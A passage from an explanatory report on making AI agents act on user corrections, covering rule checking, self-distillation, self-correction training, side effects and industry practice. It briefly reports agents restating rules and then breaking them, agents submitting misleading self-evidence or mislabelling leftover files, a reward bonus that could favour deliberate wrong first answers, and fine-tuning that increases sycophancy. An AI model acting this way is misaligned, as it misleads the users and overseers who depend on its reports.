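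*ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to rule files. The system attaches the relevant rules to each step of a coding agent's plan. Before the agent can start the next step, it has to submit evidence that it followed each rule, such as a passage of code or a test. Across 36 coding sessions, rule following rose from 51% to 80% with the system. But the agent supplies the evidence itself, so if it misunderstands a rule, it can submit evidence that is convincing but wrong.

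### The access-compliance gap

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) combine rules with automatic checks, starting from users' corrections. They first measured how often agents repeat a corrected mistake when the correction is available to them.

Their test draws on one user's work with coding agents over about two months. In 32 long transcripts, they found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with the user's correction. They turned 19 of these into new tasks with 29 checks, covering areas such as clean-up, workflow and style, and used the other 123 to build the rules and memories. The tasks never mentioned the preferences being tested. The table shows average compliance over six models.

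| What the agent had | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules in the context | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with a defined scope, criteria and checking | 70.1% |

The agents failed 45% of the checks even with every rule in the context, a shortfall called the access-compliance gap. Some agents acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in their plans, then broke it. Picking out the relevant rules made no real difference, so the agents were not simply overlooking them among the others.

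The last condition added explicit scope, written criteria and checking together, so the extra 16 points cannot be attributed to checking alone. The 29 checks came from a single user, so the percentages are also specific to what that person cared about.

### From a complaint to a check

One of the corrections concerned temporary files: "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." TellOnce would handle it in five stages.

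1. **Learning.** A model decides whether the message contains a lasting requirement. It reads the recent conversation to find out what "them" refers to, but any rule it writes must rest on the user's own words. It then compares the rule with those already stored and revises an existing one where it can. "For this refactor only" would mark an instruction as temporary, and TellOnce would not save it.
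2. **Scoping.** The rule records where it applies and any exceptions. This one applies when a task may create files in the workspace. If the user had said to keep the logs in one project, that exception would stay attached to the rule.
3. **Compiling.** TellOnce decides how to check the rule. An ordinary program can check a few simple kinds, such as a word limit. Deciding whether a file is temporary takes judgement, so a second model would have to do it. The compiled check specifies when to look (before the agent finishes), what evidence to use (the final workspace) and what counts as a violation.
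4. **Validating.** A model writes between three and nine test cases. For this rule they might include a folder with a leftover `debug.log`, a clean folder, and a task that created no files. A separate model call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers. TellOnce activates the check only if those labels agree and the check itself gets every case right. After three failed revisions, it keeps a clear rule as plain guidance.
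5. **Checking.** In a later task, the agent sees the rule at the start. Before it delivers its answer, the checker examines the workspace and reports that the rule was satisfied, was violated, does not apply, or cannot be judged. If files remain, the agent has to revise its work, up to three times per user message. It can appeal once if it thinks the checker is wrong.

The first two stages worked well in a separate test with 192 instructions. TellOnce saved 113 of the 120 that were meant to last and rejected all 48 that concerned only the current task. The saved rules kept the full meaning of 105 of the 120 lasting instructions, so about one in eight was lost or altered before any agent could follow it.

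### What the checks added

In the main experiment, three simulated users with fixed preferences corrected the agents during a series of learning tasks. Zhou and colleagues then froze the stored rules and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. One set of tasks, ClawArena, consists of questions about a workspace whose files change over time, and the other is travel planning. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the agent broke at least one preference, so lower is better. PGMem was the best of the competing memory systems.

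| Tasks and model | No memory | PGMem | All learned rules as text | Relevant rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
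| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

TellOnce had the fewest violations in all six settings, but checking was not always the main reason. With GPT-5.6 Luna on ClawArena, violations fell by 65 points, 45 of which came from putting the learned rules in the context as plain text. Selecting the relevant rules removed another 5 points, and checking and revision removed the last 15. On the travel tasks, the plain-text rules alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on ClawArena, the plain-text rules helped much less, and checking contributed more than half of the improvement.

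Requests to revise the finished answer removed only 2 to 5 points on ClawArena. Most of the benefit of checking therefore came earlier, while the agent was still working.

The agents followed more of their users' preferences and completed their tasks about as well as before. TellOnce's task scores were never more than 1.6 points below the best alternative. In a separate test on 49 coding tasks, TellOnce learned from feedback on the quality of earlier work, and first-attempt scores rose by just under two points with both models tested.

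Ma's system did poorly in the same comparison. On ClawArena with Luna, it left violations at 99.3%, barely below the 99.8% without memory. It was designed for coding plans and for rules that developers write, but here it had to learn preferences from conversation and apply them to other kinds of work. The result suggests that gains like the rise from 51% to 80% depend on the setting.

TellOnce may help less in everyday use than it did in testing, where the users were simulated. In a comparison with records of five real people, the simulation was good at predicting when someone would object, but it identified the preference behind the objection only about two thirds of the time. The same model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, learned the rules, ran the checks and scored the violations. If it misread a preference the same way when checking and when scoring, the error would count as a success.

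Learning, selecting and checking rules takes extra computation, which Zhou and colleagues did not equalise between the methods. TellOnce cannot check some rules because the evidence is missing, so it can only show them to the agent. The version people can install is also weaker than the one in the experiment. In Claude Code, only simple programmed checks can stop the agent from finishing. A check that needs a second model's judgement produces a warning for later.

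### A check for leftover files

A user can build a useful check for temporary files without a second model. A program lists the folder when the task starts and again when the agent tries to finish, and calculates

leftovers = (files at the end − files at the start) − files the task was meant to produce

If anything remains, the program returns the file names and does not let the agent finish. The agent has to declare in advance which new files belong to the result, because the program cannot determine that a new `dates.py` is part of the bug fix and `test_dates.py` is not. The agent does this by filling in a short checklist that the user can see. It could still list a log file as part of the result, but the user would be able to see that false entry, unlike a silent omission.

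A second model could judge the purpose of each file, but a larger share of its objections would be false as the agent improves, as also happens when a model reviews its own answers. Suppose the second model catches 95% of real lapses and wrongly objects to 5% of clean results. If the agent leaves unneeded files behind in 10% of tasks, about a third of the objections are false. If it does so in only 1% of tasks, 84% are false. An agent that obeys false objections may delete files the user needs.

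The same two lists can guard against that. The program should also stop the agent if any file that was there at the start is missing at the end, unless the user asked for its removal. Because the program can report a deletion only after it has happened, it should copy the user's `logs` folder somewhere safe before the task begins.

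## Fine-tuning on corrections

Memories, rule files and checks don't change the model, so the software has to supply them again in every session. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. If it works, the corrected behaviour becomes the default, and the agent deletes its temporary files without a reminder in the context. The default can't fade as the context grows or be lost when the context is summarised.

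Corrections are awkward to use in ordinary fine-tuning, which needs a request and a good reply to imitate. When a user objects, the conversation contains a request, a bad reply and a complaint, but often no indication of what a good reply would have been.

### Learning from the user's next message

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (March 2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues described a way to train a model on users' complaints about its replies. A model can often improve its reply after reading a complaint. Their method trains the model to reply, without seeing the complaint, as it would have after reading it. They call this *self-distillation* because the same model is both teacher and student.

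In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user complains. The method puts the complaint into the original prompt, labelled as a future message, and recomputes the probability of every token in the reply. Each token then gets a signal:

*A*ᵢ = log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, *y*<ᵢ) − log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*<ᵢ)

Here π is the probability that the model, with its current weights, gives to a token. The conversation up to and including the request is *x*, and the user's next message is *o*. The *i*-th token of the reply is *y*ᵢ, and the tokens before it are *y*<ᵢ. The signal is positive when the complaint makes the token more likely, and training then raises the token's probability, while a negative signal lowers it. The probabilities below are invented.

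| Token | Probability without the complaint | With the complaint | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.22 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Most of the penalty falls on the comma, where the reply should have ended. A thumbs-down would have penalized the whole reply, including the correct "YES". If the user changes the subject instead of complaining, the signals are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing.

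Kleine Buening's team trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations, chosen because they contained feedback. They also trained Qwen3 8B on 14,000 conversations picked at random. The table shows benchmark scores for two of the models.

| Test | Qwen3 4B, before → after | Qwen3 8B, before → after | Qwen3 8B, random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 50.7 |
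| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard mathematics and coding (ArenaHard) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were mostly small, and the smaller model and the one trained on random conversations got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. Training models to imitate the logged replies was far more harmful, cutting Qwen3 4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9. Many of those replies came from older models, and users had complained about many of them.

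None of these benchmarks tests whether a mistake comes back after a user has corrected it. A second set of experiments comes closer, using a simulated user who wanted short, casual summaries that a beginner could follow and a model that updated its weights as the user responded. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3 4B to the original in more than 85% of comparisons, and after 200 in more than 95%. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. Qwen3 8B also learned three compatible preferences in turn and kept the earlier ones.

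These are good results, but in the first test the same model played the user and judged the summaries. A style preference also affects every reply, so the model gets constant practice, whereas an agent needs to delete its files only once, at the end of a long task.

### Which corrections should become the default

People often put several requests into one message. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a message that combines a factual correction, a length limit, a request for a kitchen analogy and a request for an unrelated poem. A model trained on the whole message might start using kitchen analogies with everyone.

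The method, published in August 2026, splits the feedback into parts and checks, for each part, whether a reply could fully satisfy the original request without satisfying that part. Let *V* be the set of replies that satisfy the request, and *V*(*c*) the subset of those replies that also satisfy part *c* of the feedback.

- If *V*(*c*) = *V*, every good reply already has to satisfy *c*. The part is a required fix, like the factual correction.
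- If *V*(*c*) is smaller than *V* but not empty, the part is an optional preference, like the analogy.
- If the part is vague, contradicts the request or asks for something else, the method learns nothing from it.

The original model does this sorting. Qwen3 8B labeled 19.4% of the parts it extracted from real feedback as fixes, 42.9% as preferences and 37.7% as neither. If those labels are roughly right, only about a fifth of user feedback should change a model's default behavior.

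The method then trains two adapters, the small removable sets of weights that Self-Direction also used. One learns the fixes by self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour. The other learns from the preferences. It reads the request and the finished reply, then either leaves the reply alone or outputs the changes to make. If it outputs changes, the model revises the reply once.

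Li and colleagues compared this with other methods on MemoryBench, where a simulated user gives feedback and the test consists of new requests. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | Ministral3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Best retrieval or memory system | 49.0 | 49.6 |
| Self-distillation from whole messages | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| Fixes only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
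| Fixes and preferences, learned separately | 55.9 | 53.2 |

No memory system beat the untrained model on average. When Li's team trained one adapter on both fixes and preferences, Ministral3 scored 51.1, no better than it did without using the preferences. This supports training separate adapters, although the second adapter also rechecks every reply, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the recheck.

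Revising a good reply can make it worse, as also happens when a model reviews its own answers. When the training data had no examples in which the right decision was to leave the reply unchanged, Ministral3's IFEval score fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

Feedback from real users helped less than feedback from simulated users. After training on the real feedback, Ministral3 gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, and its MMLU-Pro score barely changed. A model rated the feedback fully usable for 97.0% of the tasks with simulated users but only 50.4% of those with real users. Results that rest on simulated users, including several below, are therefore probably somewhat optimistic.

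### Training the skill of correction

Fine-tuning can also target the general skill of correcting mistakes. The obvious method, training the model to imitate wrong answers followed by right ones, falls short for reasons that Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to answer 500 competition-style mathematics problems, then to look for a mistake and answer again, without telling it whether its first answer was right. The figures below are shares of the 500 problems.

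| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating its own successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Imitation failed in two ways. First, the training examples contained mistakes the model had made before training, so as training went on, it got better at fixing those mistakes and worse at fixing its new ones. Second, the model learned that repeating its first answer was the safest choice. When the researchers added examples of right answers left unchanged to the paired data, review no longer turned any wrong answers right or right answers wrong, and accuracy was 55.0% both before and after.

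Their alternative, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. In the first stage, it rewards a right second answer while holding the first answer close to what the untrained model would write, so that the two answers come apart. In the second, it rewards both answers and adds a bonus:

bonus = *α* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* is a positive number. The bonus rewards changing a wrong answer to a right one and penalizes the reverse. In principle it could also encourage a model to get the first answer wrong and then correct it, but first-answer accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

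Before SCoRe training, review lowered the model's accuracy on mathematics by 11.2 points. After training, review raised it by 4.4 points. SCoRe mostly taught the model to leave correct answers alone, which accounts for 14.4 points of the 15.6-point improvement. Fixing more wrong answers accounts for only 1.2. For short programming tasks, Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the share of tasks fixed on review rose more, from 7.9% to 15.2%.

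SCoRe takes a lot of compute because the model has to produce new attempts throughout training. *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by collecting all the attempts once, from the original model. After each wrong answer, the model gets an automated message that the answer is wrong and a request to think again, up to five attempts in all. Each conversation gets a score *R*, which is higher for early success and lower for repeated answers. The model is then trained to imitate the final replies, with weights proportional to e^(*R*/*β*). With *β* = 0.1, the paper's setting, a conversation that scores 0.1 higher gets about 2.7 times the weight.

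| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| Plain imitation of five-turn corrections | 54.9% | 50.0% |
| SCoRe | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| UFO, a costlier reinforcement learning method | 60.2% | 56.1% |
| DRIFT | 60.5% | 55.6% |

These figures are the shares of problems solved within five attempts, averaged over six tests. Three of the tests are multiple choice, so a model can succeed by trying the options in turn, and Mu and colleagues found examples of such blind guessing. Even so, a model that avoids rejected options improves on the solvers in *Feedback Friction*, which kept returning to them. The mathematics results are harder to explain by guessing. On one set of 500 problems, Qwen2.5 3B's score rose from 40.2% to 58.2%, compared with 51.2% after reinforcement learning on single answers.

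### Training for long conversations

Laban and Hayashi found that models do much worse when a request arrives in pieces. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *FOUND IN CONVERSATION*, trained five small models to close this gap. The models first learned from examples to ask for missing details instead of guessing. Each model then served as its own teacher. The teacher received all the pieces in one message, the student received them one at a time, and training moved the student's final answer towards the teacher's.

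The researchers measured the share of the gap that training closed:

*R* = (after − before) / (one message − before)

Phi-4, for example, solved 89.4% of the school mathematics problems when given them in one message and 61.2% when given them in pieces. After training it solved 82.4% in pieces, so *R* = 21.2/28.2, or 75%, the lowest of the five. Both Llama models closed the whole gap, but the smaller one's score on problems given in one message fell from 60.2% to 52.6%. Teaching Llama 3.1 8B only to wait for details raised its score from 44.7% to 55.6%, and the second step raised it to 71.7%.

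In the main tests, the simulated users never retracted anything. In a small extra test, they stated false values and later corrected them, and Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as before. This suggests that the training also helps with corrections, but the result is not conclusive because the test was small and covered only one model.

*PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have already made a mistake. The experiments used ALFWorld, a text game of household chores in which a program can compute the fewest steps still needed to finish. A *pivotal mistake* is an action that increases this number or makes the task impossible. Pivotal mistakes appeared in 155 of 262 failed runs by three Qwen3 models, usually about a third of the way through.

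Most of these mistakes were recoverable. When the researchers replayed 72 such failures by Qwen3 8B from the point of the mistake, the model succeeded 8% of the time by itself and 59% of the time if they replaced the mistake with the right action. Leaving the mistake in place and supplying the right action for the next two turns worked about as well (58%).

Standard self-distillation cut the overall failure rate from 79% to 56%, but failures after a pivotal mistake only fell from 51% to 49%. The training made the original wrong action extremely unlikely without teaching the model the right one, which still had a probability below 1% at every one of these points. In about half of the 72 tasks, the model made the same kind of mistake again.

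In He's method, a larger model supplies the right action at each mistake and for the next turn or two, and the smaller model learns these actions. Qwen3 8B then completed 93.0% of the chores in a game, compared with 46.7% after standard self-distillation and 90.8% with the best rival method. The gain was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs. There the method raised another model's score by 3.2 points, while standard self-distillation raised it by 0.2. Neither test involved users, who make most of the corrections this report covers.

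### Corrections that spread too far

A user who says "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" may still want them in messages to friends. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky et al., 2024) tested 100 such instructions on Mistral 7B. It measured how much better the model followed each instruction where it applied (1 is best) and how much the model's behaviour changed elsewhere (0 is best).

| Method | Where it applies | Where it does not |
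|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Imitating replies that follow the instruction | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Training to prefer such replies to the originals | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| The researchers' method, C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

C3PO uses GPT-4 to invent requests where the instruction applies and similar ones where it does not. It then trains the model to change its replies to the first kind and repeat its old replies to the second. A model given the instruction in its prompt, along with a direction to apply it only where relevant, did badly at keeping its old replies to the second kind, so overapplying an instruction is not limited to fine-tuning. Current models are probably much better at applying an instruction in their context only where it is relevant.

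Keeping a trained behaviour from spreading to other areas is still hard when training changes all of a model's layers. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (November 2026) found that the more a model learned a behaviour in one area, the more it showed the behaviour in others. Changing the training settings or adding penalties generally could not reduce the spread without also reducing the learning, but training only the last few layers sometimes could. For example, Qwen2.5 14B learned from medical advice without showing unsafe behaviour elsewhere when training changed only its final three layers.

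### Edited facts

Correcting one fact should sometimes change related facts too. If a footballer changes clubs, the model should update the player's league and home stadium but not the player's nationality. *Knowledge editing* changes a few selected weights to replace one fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that such edits often failed to update related facts. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models do worse as more steps of reasoning separate a question from the edited fact.

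*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) shows that the problem persists in five editing methods tested on GPT-J, an old model with 6 billion weights. On average, the methods updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and broke 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The best method updated 68.2% and broke 54.5%. The paper's own method plans related changes together and refuses edits that look risky, which improved both measures by at least 7%. A note in the context is usually a safer way to correct a single wrong fact.

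### Forgetting other skills

Training on new material can also make a model worse at things it already does well, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. The usual remedy is to mix in examples of the old skills, and *MSSR* (2026) describes this as the most practical option for large models. But someone who fine-tunes another company's model often doesn't have its original training data.

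In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of a model during training to find where forgetting happens. Most of it was in the *output embeddings*, the numbers the model uses to score each token in its vocabulary, and specifically in those of tokens that rarely appear in the new data. This makes sense because each training step raises the score of the token that comes next and lowers the others a little, so training only lowers the score of a token that never appears.

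A one-line change to the training algorithm removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion weights, without slowing the new learning. Repairing the affected embeddings after training recovered less than 5%. The change should matter most when the new data has a narrow vocabulary, as a set of corrections from one project may well have.

Fine-tuning can cause losses other than forgetting. The training that Cheng's team used to counter contextual drag made GPT-OSS-20B worse at using correct drafts.

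### Learning from a user who is wrong

Self-distillation treats the user's next message as a guide to a better reply. Suppose a model correctly says that 51 is not prime, and a user objects. If the objection lowers the model's probability for the word "not" from 0.9 to 0.3, the training signal for that word is log(0.3/0.9), or about −1.1, which makes the right answer less likely. These numbers are invented, but the signal is negative whenever the objection lowers the word's probability. If a model gives in to mistaken objections in conversation, self-distillation would therefore train the error into its weights.

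Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a well-meaning user from one trying to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's message, so that the model can discount bad feedback, but they did not test this. Li's method discards feedback that conflicts with the request, but it relies on the model to recognise the conflict, which a sycophantic model may not do.

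Sincere feedback carries a risk too. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on people's preferences with the original model and with prompts that described those preferences. People preferred the fine-tuned models, even though the preference data was two years old. But fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and people favoured both traits. Another round of training on those judgements could strengthen them. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that checking feedback will become a bigger obstacle than obtaining it.

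### What companies do with corrections

According to Kleine Buening's team, what users reveal in their follow-up messages "is typically discarded". They are academics describing the industry from outside, and companies do use some feedback. For example, user ratings helped shape OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which changed the model for everyone, including people who had never rated a reply.

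None of this research shows how often companies update deployed models from written corrections. A user who corrects a commercial chatbot has no way to tell whether the message will affect a later version.

Companies usually serve many users from one set of weights, so a change to those weights affects all of them. An adapter can be limited to a single user or team, because the software loads it only for their requests. Adapters may also be easy to combine. When Stephan's team added together pairs of adapters trained on different instructions, the model followed both instructions about as well as it had followed each alone, though the team tried only ten pairs.

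### Fine-tuning or a written rule

| | Rule or note in the context | Adapter | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | With the next message | After a training run | With the next version of the model |
| Main cost | Extra tokens in every request | Training data, computing time and testing | Training and testing a model for everyone |
| Reaches | Sessions that load the text | Requests that load the adapter | Everyone who uses that version |
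| To undo it | Edit or delete the text | Stop loading the adapter | Return to an earlier version or train again |

Training an adapter can take little data and computing time. Chen and colleagues adapted their models to database queries and function calls with 45 to 201 examples and at most six hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Preparing good examples and testing for side effects probably take more effort than the training itself. A written rule is also easier to inspect, because anyone can read it, whereas finding out what an adapter has changed requires testing the model.

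Fine-tuning is rarely worth the trouble for one person's rule about temporary files. It makes more sense for a company whose agents leave files behind in thousands of projects despite a clear rule. The training data should include projects where the agent has to keep its logs, or the agent may learn to delete those too. It should also show the agent finding a leftover file late in a task and removing it, because training only on runs without leftover files gives the agent no examples of correcting the mistake.
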